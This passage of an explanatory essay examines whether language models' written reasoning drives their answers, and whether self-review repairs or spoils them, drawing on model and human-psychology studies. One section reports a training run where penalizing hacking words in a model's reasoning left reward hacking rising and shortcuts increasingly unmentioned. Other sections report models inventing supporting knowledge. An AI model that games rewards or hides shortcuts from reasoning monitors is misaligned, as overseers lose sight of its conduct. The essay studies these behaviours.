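A second kind of test alters the reasoning. Experimenters cut a chain of thought short or insert an error, then ask the model to answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the missing or altered part apparently made no difference. Tamera Lanham and colleagues used both methods in 2023 and found that models' answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others, so the findings offer some support to each side.

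Such a test can be misread in two ways. First, a model that can answer from the question alone may still answer correctly when its reasoning is damaged, even if it would normally use that reasoning. Second, many chains of thought end by stating the answer. Suppose a chain works out that four boxes of six eggs hold 24 eggs and ends with "The answer is 24." Corrupting the last third of the chain may change that sentence to "The answer is 25." If the model then answers 25, this shows that it used the last line, but not that the last third contained any important reasoning.

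In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of the solutions to a set of school mathematics problems, which lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed only the sentence that stated the answer and repeated the test, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. On 60 artificial problems whose solutions did not end with the answer, corrupting the first third mattered instead, lowering accuracy by 77 points.

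Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Several models with about 7 billion weights then answered correctly at most 2% of the time. Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, followed it in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%.

This is weaker support than it can seem for the view that reasoning only justifies an answer already held. Garcia concludes only that a model reading a finished chain can copy the stated answer instead of working it out, which is little evidence of what happened while the chain was being written, when there was no final line to copy. Garcia probed models during writing and found that they had settled on their answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. The possibility of copying therefore weakens some of the evidence for the view, and the probes are evidence against it, at least for arithmetic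 in open models of up to 32 billion weights. The losses that He, Fan and colleagues measured when they erased reasoning on competition mathematics are also evidence against it, since a model can't easily reach the answer before the reasoning when a problem needs many dependent steps.

### Writing the reasons and using them

The view is more plausible for questions that a model can answer at once. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for the influence of a model's initial leaning on such questions, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They split a chain of thought into two parts. The model first writes reasons R in response to a question Q, and then chooses an answer A on the basis of both. The probability of getting a particular set of reasons and a particular answer is therefore

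P(R and A, given Q) = P(R, given Q) × P(A, given Q and R).

A model's prior leaning could affect which reasons it writes or what it concludes from them.

Wan and colleagues measured each model's leaning by having it answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning and recording the probability it gave every option. They counted a belief as strong if nearly all the probability was on one option and weak if it was spread evenly. They then let the model write its reasons and had four other language models vote on which answer those reasons supported.

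Most of the reported details are for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasons, argued more for one answer and less against the others, and supported its original answer more often. The initial belief also affected how the model used the reasons. The final answer depended a good deal on how relevant and complete they were when the belief was weak, but less when it was strong.

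Some of this has an explanation other than bias. A model needs fewer words for a question it finds easy, and a confident answer is often right, so keeping it may be sensible. But Mistral-7B also tended to keep its answer when it was confident and wrong, which looks more like bias. Keeping a belief is still a less serious failing than strengthening it, which is what happens in belief entrenchment.

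Wan and colleagues also gave one model the reasons that another had written. They selected cases in which the reasons seemed sufficient to settle the question but supported a different answer from the reader's initial one. This shows how often the reader followed them:

| Type of question | Model reading the reasons | Strong initial belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50% | 64% | 78% |
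| Common sense | Mistral-7B | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The other model's reasons could be wrong, so rejecting them was not always a mistake. But the table shows that the same kind of text has a different effect depending on what the reader already favored.

Chain of thought generally improved accuracy more on algebra problems than on common-sense questions, which roughly fits the idea that reasoning about common-sense questions is mostly justification. On algebra problems, it raised the three models' accuracy by 13, 19 and 28 percentage points. On common-sense questions, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 2 points and raised Llama3-8B's by 4. But it raised OLMo2-7B's by 14, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to OLMo2-7B's weaker initial beliefs.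 None of the three was a reasoning model, and they note that they did not study models that switch between lines of thought partway through.

### When the answer flips and the reasons don't

If reasons determine an answer, they should change when the answer does. Jeripity Venkata tested this on eight newer models, some of them reasoning models, with 200 factual questions and a document that gave a false answer to each. In one condition, the conversation already contained the model's own answer to the question, and the user then said they had found a source that disagreed. In another, the model was instructed to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

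In 71 cases, a model followed the document in one condition and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and compared the reasoning from the two conditions using a standard measure of similarity in meaning, on which identical texts score 1. The average score was 0.784, only slightly below the 0.817 for cases where the model gave the same answer in both conditions. Reasoning about two different questions scored 0.140.

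In one case, the document falsely described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. In both of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who had discovered a famous comet and taught the guitar. In one, it then suggested that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and accepted the document's claim. In the other, it wrote that the claim did not fit the information it had. It rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 both times.

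Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the text displays what the model knows, with a little justification added. That description seems right, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds that the reasons came after the answer. The similarity measure responds strongly to topic, so two texts that list the same facts will score high even if they draw opposite conclusions. The instructions also differed between the conditions, and a person might reasonably recall the same three facts about Seki in both cases but defer to a document in only one. The result does show that someone who read only the facts could not have predicted the answer.

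The models also differed, and GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer. In the examples that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o gave specific facts when its earlier answer was in the conversation, but wrote that it had no specific knowledge when instructed to rely on what it knew. In the three models with visible internal reasoning, that reasoning changed more between opposite answers than the reply did, although Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the difference. Comparisons between models are uncertain because each model had only 3 to 13 flips.

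Some of the responses resemble choice blindness. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, though none exists. An automatic search flagged 15% of Llama's document-following answers for claiming such independent knowledge, and Jeripity Venkata's corrected estimate is about 9%. For the other models, the uncorrected rates were between 4% and 6%. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, Jeripity Venkata confirmed only one whose reasoning had concluded that the document was wrong. A model's reasons therefore almost always agree with its answer, so this agreement can't be a sign that the answer is good.

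### When training penalizes what the reasoning mentions

Developers can also make written reasoning less revealing without meaning to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

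Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the fall. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

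The result shows that training can change what a model writes about its behavior without improving the behavior, but not that the reasoning was mere justification to begin with. Before the penalty took effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. Mercier and Sperber describe a human parallel, in which people defend an opinion more stubbornly once they have stated it or expect to have to justify it to others.

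## The view that revision depends on seeing the conflict and having a check

On a third view, someone who writes out their reasoning may repair some inconsistencies and merely defend others, depending on whether they see both conflicting statements and have some way to tell which is wrong. A student who gets 24 at the top of a page and 42 at the bottom for the same sum can see both numbers and add again. A voter who opposes a tax in March and supports it under another name in June may not notice the conflict, and may have no way to tell which position is wrong.

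This view predicts that writing at length about one statement will do little to remove its conflict with another statement the writer isn't thinking about. It also predicts that putting the two side by side will make answers more consistent. But if the writer has no good check, the answers may be consistent but wrong.

### Writing reasons for one version of a choice

Framing effects are a good test of the first prediction, because someone who has read only one description of a choice has no conflict to notice. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave 365 Princeton students a selection of seven framing problems from earlier research. In the best known, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some students read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.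 Others read that 400 people would die under program A, while program B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programs are the same in both versions, but 28% of students who read about lives saved chose program B, compared with 68% of those who read about deaths.

Half of the students also had to write a brief rationale for each choice. All seven problems still produced substantial framing effects, and writing reasons did not reliably shrink any of them, though it should have if the effects came from careless reading. In a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, writing reasons even seemed to create an effect, since switching from survival rates to death rates changed the choices only of students who gave reasons. LeBoeuf and Shafir give that result little weight because it was the only significant one among 28 tests of whether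 more thought changed a framing effect. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were just as susceptible to framing as the rest.

In a second experiment, 292 students answered both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart and with different names for the programs. This time the more reflective students were more consistent, with 79% making the same choice in both versions, compared with 65% of the others. But the wording had influenced their first answers as strongly as it had influenced the other students'. LeBoeuf and Shafir infer that reflective students were more likely to notice the repeated problem and match their second answer to their first. A student who read about lives saved first would then stay with the safe program, and one who read about deaths first would stay with the gamble. When Levin and colleagues separated the two versions by a week, reflective people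 were no more consistent than others.

An earlier experiment seems to conflict with this. Sieck and Yates found in 1997 that people who wrote a justification showed a smaller framing effect in the disease problem. But LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that those participants had to think about the problem for 50 minutes before choosing. Even then, the share who preferred the safe program differed by 18 percentage points between the two versions, and writing did not help on every problem. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that such a long delay may lead people to elaborate on the problem or distract them from the original wording.

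Elaboration would fit the conditional view well. Someone who writes for long enough may work out that saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and so write the second description themselves. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but it is a reason not to conclude too much from the Princeton students' brief rationales.

When people write short lists of reasons, the reasons seem to reflect the wording of the problem. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020), people listed their arguments about a similar problem. Those who read the version about gains listed arguments for the safe option earlier and more often than those who read the version about losses, and this difference partly explained their choices. A writer who rereads such a list will find reasons that agree with the choice, because the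 same description influenced both.

### Putting two beliefs side by side

The disease problem has no correct answer, so it can't show whether people who notice a conflict keep the better of two beliefs, but factual questions can. In two experiments reported in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo asked participants sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Among participants who answered in that order, with no reminder of the relevant facts before the first question, 20.5% contradicted themselves. Among those who answered in the opposite order, 8% did. This resembles the Socratic effect, but with beliefs about ordinary facts.

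Participants then saw their three answers together and could say which they wanted to change. Those whose answers conflicted were much more likely to want a change, and in the second experiment, 97% of the changes they chose were to an answer that was part of the conflict. Sommer and Lombrozo did not record what people would change their answers to, so the result shows that people could locate a conflict once they saw it, but not that they resolved it correctly. Some of the conflicts may also have been less serious than they looked. Among people with inconsistent answers to such questions, 42% blamed their answers, while 56% said they had interpreted a question differently.

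Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, tested whether people revise toward the truth. The participants, 575 adults in the United States, first answered four physics problems. In one, a claw on the ceiling of a train moving at a steady 100 miles per hour drops a ball. The ball keeps the train's forward speed and lands directly below the claw, but many people think it will land behind that point. Participants then answered four questions about forces on a body that moves steadily, such as whether someone standing at the equator, where the ground moves at about 1,000 miles per hour, would feel a backward push. Most knew that the person would not. Finally, participants answered the original four problems again.

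Many people had now given answers that implied opposite things about motion, but giving them changed little by itself. The average score of a group that received no further help went from 2.37 to 2.43 out of four, which is not a reliable difference. A second group was told, before the questions about forces, to think about what their new answers implied for the earlier ones, and its average rose from 2.35 to 2.75. A third group read the implication itself, including the statement that the floor won't slip away beneath a person who jumps inside a steadily moving vehicle, and its average rose from 2.23 to 2.61.

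No one told people in the second group which of their beliefs was right, but their confidence gave them something like a check. Participants had been more confident about the forces on their own bodies than about falling objects, and those who revised mostly did so in favor of the belief they were surer of. However, the instruction may have helped them choose, because it also told them that the new problems would improve their understanding. The third group was told the conclusion explicitly, and 74% agreed with it, but afterward the group answered correctly only 65% of the time. Bascandziev suggests that many people either did not see a contradiction or did not know how to resolve it.

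### Rules that people endorse and break

Economists have run a stricter version of this test, in which people see exactly how their own statements conflict and may change either one. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted rules from the standard theory of rational choice to make choices for them. One such rule, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. About 85% of participants endorsed each rule, while only about 10% endorsed rules that required the opposite, so participants weren't simply agreeing with everything.

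Participants then chose among lotteries and often broke the rules they had endorsed. Someone might pick a 20% chance of $10 when the alternatives were a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switch to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 option was absent. This breaks the rule that the presence of an unchosen option should not change the choice. People who endorsed a rule were no less likely to break it than people who did not.

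Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict on one screen, with an explanation of what the rule would have chosen. Participants could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of the conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict as it was in 37%. The shares varied a great deal by rule:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped rule | Left conflict |
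|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice returns (consistency) | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options that nobody picks (irrelevant alternatives) | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C (transitivity) | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Keep the same preference when a part shared by both lotteries changes (branch independence) | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third (independence) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
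| Choose the lottery with better chances at every prize level (dominance) | 29% | 21% | 49% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people changed both things, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) later reanalyzed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes* and ran a new experiment with 451 people that focused on irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules. They also found evidence that people regard their violations of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity as mistakes, but found no such evidence for the other four rules. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. If so, a reader can have two statements on the same screen and not see that they conflict. That explanation is plausible for independence and dominance, which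 require comparing several probabilities, but less convincing for consistency, the simplest of the six rules.

Other economists doubt that the rule should override a person's choice when the two conflict. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, describe two lotteries that each offer a 20% chance of €30. The first also offers a 42% chance of €9, and the second a 38% chance of €9, so the first is better by the dominance rule. But a single random number determines both payments, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30. A person who would bitterly regret that outcome might choose the second lottery, and might still choose it after hearing the rule.

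Herweg and colleagues changed the design so that participants could see such reasons. They also left out the implausible opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. Participants could revise all their answers, not only the conflicting ones. Of the violations they could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Choices between lotteries reflect preferences, so no calculation can settle whether a person should change the choice or drop the rule.

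### What a transcript leaves out

A model in a new conversation usually can't see its earlier answers, and more reasoning about the current question doesn't supply them. Arcuschin and colleagues measured how often a model's separate answers contradict each other, using 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. They asked each question ten times in separate conversations. They counted a pair as contradictory only if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other, and if its errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on questions of that type. These criteria exclude most random slips.

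In some of the contradictory pairs, a model gave the same film different release dates in the two conversations, and each date supported the answer it gave there. In others, it changed its standard for comparison. A reader can see the contradiction only by comparing the two transcripts.

The rates differed widely among the models tested, which are now old. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 0.14%. The length of the reasoning barely correlated with the contradictions. When the researchers raised the limit on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 64,000, contradictions became slightly more common. The model had declined to answer some questions for lack of information at the lower limit, but at the higher one it invented reasons to answer yes or no.

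One comparison doesn't fit the conditional view well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on 1.84% of pairs without extended reasoning and on 0.04% with the shorter reasoning limit, even though it answered the two versions in separate conversations. A likely reason is that a model that recalls two dates correctly and compares them carefully will get both versions right, so its answers will agree. A model therefore doesn't always need to see the conflict, at least when it can reach the truth independently each time.

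The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues think that models often lean toward yes or no before they reason and then write a justification, partly because some of that lean could be detected in the models' internal states beforehand. They allow that different wording might instead lead a model to recall different facts. In that case, the written reasoning would be the actual basis for the model's answers, but the recalled facts would be inconsistent.

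A model may miss a contradiction even when it is in the prompt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on contradictory statements about the positions of imaginary places. The prompt asked them either to infer how two places were related or to point out that the statements were inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15% of 380 cases, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, and o4-mini, a later reasoning model, in 99%.

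Open-weight models have not matched that near-perfect score on harder tests. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models read a long chain of logical steps and a premise that contradicted it. Most followed the chain to its end and answered "True". Larger reasoning models caught the contradiction more often, but no reasoning model reached the benchmark's 95% threshold. For four of the five smaller reasoning models that allowed the comparison, the contradiction was easier to catch when it appeared near the final question than when it came before the chain. A conflict in a model's input can therefore have little influence on its answer. Similarly, participants in Bascandziev's first group gave conflicting answers minutes apart and did not revise them.

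### Why the check should be easier than the problem

A conflict between two answers doesn't show which one is wrong. A check is most useful when it is much easier than finding the answer, as it is for the written rows of cups. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a fairly long search by hand, but you can confirm that 89 and 97 work with one multiplication. The same is true of sudokus and of many programs with good tests.

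Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, and its attempts are independent. In ten attempts, it will produce at least one right solution with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If it can tell right solutions from wrong ones, it will therefore solve about 89% of such puzzles, compared with only 20% if it picks one of its ten attempts at random. The attempts are equally good in both cases, so the whole gain comes from the check.

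Questions that rely on memory usually offer no such advantage. If a model gives the wrong release date for a film and then reviews its answer without looking anything up, the correction has to come from the same weights that produced the error. The review may add more text about the film, but the model has no easier way to check the date than to recall it again.

A little algebra shows how good a check has to be. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and *w* the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes accuracy by

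(1 − a) × r − a × w.

In the experiment by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but spoiled about 38% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell even though it started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A review improves accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and this becomes harder as models improve. If 90% of first answers are right, the review has to correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A reliable test makes this easy, because right answers pass it and the model has no reason to change them.

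Models sometimes have a usable check and don't apply it. Arcuschin and colleagues also looked at solutions to hard mathematics problems in which a model reached the correct answer through a step that didn't follow but presented the step as sound. When the researchers asked the same model about that step in a separate run, it classified the step as illogical. They included only cases with this pattern, so the finding doesn't show how often models can judge their own steps. The task was also easier than checking a whole solution, because the researchers had already picked out the step and the model didn't have to locate the error in a long text.

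### When words leave out what matters

Writing can help with a check only if the words contain the information the check needs. People easily recognize a friend's face but would struggle to describe it well enough for a stranger to find that friend in a crowd. Putting thoughts into words may hurt performance on tasks like this.

In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that people who described a face after seeing it were worse at recognizing it later than people who had not described it. They called this verbal overshadowing, theorizing that the description interferes with the visual memory. Researchers have since reported similar effects for colors, maps, tastes and music. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), 31 laboratories repeated the face experiment and found that the effect depended on timing. A description given immediately after a video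 lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 to 25 in the original experiments. With the original timing, the effect was close to its original size.

Writing out reasons can also worsen judgments about arguments. Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, asked students to read pairs of stories and rate how well they matched. Students who wrote reasons before rating the pairs rated the stories as better matches overall, and were worse at telling deep similarities from superficial ones. In one story, a hawk gives feathers to a hunter who has shot at her with featherless arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A good analogy is a story about a country that sells computers to a neighbor whose badly aimed missiles have missed it, and receives a similar promise. A poor analogy also has a bird, a hunter and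 feathers, but the hunter breaks his promise and shoots the bird with an arrow that carries her own feathers.

Sieck and colleagues explain this by how easily people can put different points into words. Noting that both stories have a bird takes far fewer words than setting out how one event causes another in each. Writing the easy points makes them more prominent in the writer's mind, so they count for more in the judgment. On this account, giving reasons should help people when they can readily put the relevant considerations into words, and harm their judgment when they can't. That would also explain the benefit from writing that Sieck had reported two years earlier in the disease problem, since its numbers are easy to write down.

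Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether chain of thought harms models on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. They gave models of the time versions of six such kinds of task, and chain of thought significantly lowered accuracy on three. In the first, models saw examples and then judged whether strings of letters fit a hidden pattern, which people do better by feel than by searching for a rule. The second was face recognition, and the third was learning to sort items into categories when the obvious rule has exceptions. Accuracy did not clearly drop on the other three, which is unsurprising because people and models differ in ways that matter for some tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the result as evidence that psychology can help researchers find the weak points of written reasoning.

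The models in that experiment are now out of date, and more recent tests, which use different tasks, suggest that the problem persists in a different form. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, found that extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics. Its explanation is that a model's first intuition is sometimes right, and further deliberation can lead the model to abandon it. These questions are easy enough to put into words, so Sieck and colleagues' explanation for analogies may not apply.

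A missing check could explain some of these losses. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tracked the answers reasoning models would give at successive points in their chains of thought, and found that they could reach the right answer and then abandon it as they continued. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models sometimes discard a correct answer supplied to them and resume reasoning. In the tests for *Thinking Past the Answer*, methods that shortened the reasoning did not consistently stop models from leaving right answers. A model that can't recognize a right answer may abandon it in a short chain of thought as well as a long one.

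## Whether models find and fix errors when asked to review their answers

A review usually takes three calls to the model. In the first, the model answers a question. In the second, it gets the question and its answer, with an instruction to look for faults, and writes a critique. In the third, it gets the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a revised answer. In some designs, the model revises its answer without writing a critique first. In others, it repeats the critique and revision until it finds no more faults or reaches a limit on rounds.

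Suppose a model is asked what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost $4, and it first answers $48. To correct itself, it has to notice that $48 is wrong, find the reason (it treated $4 as the price of one pen) and work out the right answer, $16. If it first answers $16, it has to recognize that the answer is right and keep it. A model that always finds something to criticize might correct the $48 but also change a correct $16 to a wrong answer. An experiment that includes only wrong first answers can't show how often a model makes that second kind of change.

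### Repaired and spoiled answers

The earlier formula gave the change in accuracy from the share of first answers that are right (*a*), the share of wrong answers repaired (*r*) and the share of right answers spoiled (now *h* instead of *w*). Accuracy after the review is therefore

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

The first term is the right answers that stay right after the review, and the second is the wrong answers that the model corrects. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already divided self-correction into these two abilities.

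Suppose a review repairs each wrong answer with probability r = 0.20 and spoils each right one with probability h = 0.06. If a weak solver gets 50 of 100 questions right, the review repairs 10 wrong answers and spoils 3 right ones on average, so accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If a stronger solver gets 80 right, the review repairs 4 wrong answers and spoils 4.8 right ones on average, so accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.792. The stronger solver loses accuracy because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

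Repairs and losses cancel out when a = r/(r + h), which is about 0.77 in this example. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that accuracy approaches this value if the model keeps reviewing its answers. With these rates, each round closes 26% of the remaining gap, raising the weak solver's accuracy and lowering the strong one's. Yang and colleagues predicted accuracy over five rounds from a single round of review, and their predictions closely matched the results for models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. But the calculation assumes that *r* and *h* stay the same from round to round, which may not hold if a model repairs its easiest errors first.

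When a model's first answers are mostly right, reviewing them can lower its accuracy even if only a small share of the right answers become wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that a model with 95% of its first answers right will lose accuracy if it changes more than 1 in 19 of those right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrects every error.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured how often 29 open-weight models corrected their wrong answers and how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. Two of the models each corrected 35% of their wrong answers, but one lost accuracy overall and the other gained. Llama-3.1-70B started with 89% of its answers right on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It changed 5.4% of those right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B did the same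 to 19.1% of its right answers on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points because it had started with only 17.4% right.

That starting figure is suspiciously low. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, recorded 82% for the same model on a sample of the same test. Some of Zhang's prompts asked directly for a final answer, and the scoring counted as wrong any answer that the software couldn't read. So much of the gain may have come from giving the model a proper chance to answer rather than from the model finding mistakes.

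Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a stronger model in the same study, first answered 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics problems correctly, which left only 99 errors to fix. When asked to review its answers, it corrected 27 of those errors but changed 31 of its right answers (2.5%) to wrong ones, so its total fell to 1,216.

Under this formula, a strong model won't necessarily lose accuracy, because it may also be better at leaving right answers alone. The rates also depend on how the request is worded. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to the reading questions, with five different instructions to reconsider. All five lowered accuracy on average, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. When the instructions pushed harder for a switch, the additional right answers that models spoiled outnumbered the additional wrong answers they fixed.

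### The early claims and the replies

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) made the loop popular with *Self-Refine*, in which one model writes the answer, the critique and the revision without extra training. They reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, including writing dialogue and improving computer code, but the gain on school mathematics problems was close to zero.

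In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), the model tries a task, receives a signal of success or failure, writes a short note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its input. This method solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with a reported 80% for GPT-4 alone. The model wrote its own tests for these programs, but running them gave it information that it couldn't get by rereading the code.

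Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that many of the reported gains did not show that models could find their own errors. In some experiments, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore never got to change a right answer, which makes *h* zero. Even random guessing raises accuracy under that rule. If a model gets 60% of a set of five-option questions right and picks another option at random whenever it learns that it was wrong, one guess in four will succeed, raising accuracy to 70%.

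They tested GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems with and without the stopping signal. With the signal, its number of right answers rose from 191 to 195. Without it, a single round of review lowered the number to 183. Reitich inferred from these totals that GPT-4 must have corrected exactly 4 of its 9 wrong answers with the signal, and must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones without it. The totals aren't enough to determine how many wrong answers it corrected without the signal.

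Some reported gains from self-correction also came from instructions that the first prompt could have made clear. One Self-Refine task was to write a text that included every word on a list. The prompt for the critique made this requirement clear, but the prompt for the first answer did not, and revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first answers scored 82%, and revision lowered the score to 75%.

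In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found the same problems in much of the literature. Reflexion, for example, used correct answers to generate its feedback on some question-answering tasks. Some other methods gave the model a search engine for its revision but not for its first answer, so their results couldn't show that revising was better than searching before answering. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown, under fair conditions, that models can correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone.

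Kamoi and colleagues also found that models could correct themselves when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or when developers had trained them to do so on large amounts of data. Prompting alone could work on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models mainly struggle to critique their answers, since they could usually improve an answer given reliable feedback.

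The negative results may have been due to the models of the time. GPT-4 and its contemporaries were not trained to write long chains of thought, and they are much less capable than today's best models.

### Methods compared on the same questions

Tie and colleagues built a benchmark called CorrectBench to compare correction methods. They applied 11 methods to models ranging from GPT-3.5 to the reasoning model o3-mini, using about 100 questions from each of seven tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Here is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for Self-Refine and for Reflexion with and without outside tools:

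| Test | First answers right | Self-Refine | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 80.8% | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 80.0% | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.6% | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 61.2% | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 |
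| MATH (competition mathematics) | 75.1% | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 |

The results for Reflexion support the earlier criticism, since it lowered accuracy on five of these six tests without tools but raised it on all six with tools. Self-Refine did better than the criticism would suggest, but its largest gain by far was on GPQA, whose questions normally have four options. The models' first answers there were right only 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A weak first prompt or trouble reading the answers may explain part of that gain, as in Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics results.

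For one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Tie and colleagues also reported what share of answers it corrected and spoiled when reviewing them with Chain-of-Verification. In this method, the model writes questions that would check its answer, answers them and then revises. On GPQA, it corrected 31.6% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.1% of its right ones. It did better on HotpotQA, correcting 52.1% and spoiling 6.7%. But its first answers were already right about 88% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 32% on GPQA. The formula therefore implies that accuracy rose to about 51% on GPQA and barely changed on HotpotQA.

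Of the models that Tie and colleagues classed as reasoning models, QwQ-32B gained considerably from review on most tests, while DeepSeek-V3, whose first answers were already among the best, gained little. Reviewing also took many more tokens. On the MATH questions, Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 tokens per question, compared with about 800 for a single answer.

### Which tasks benefit

In their June 2026 study, Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking predicts which tasks benefit from review. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), a logic puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a formula holds. One condition might be "A is true or B is false". Checking a proposed assignment is much easier than finding one, because the model can go through the conditions one at a time.

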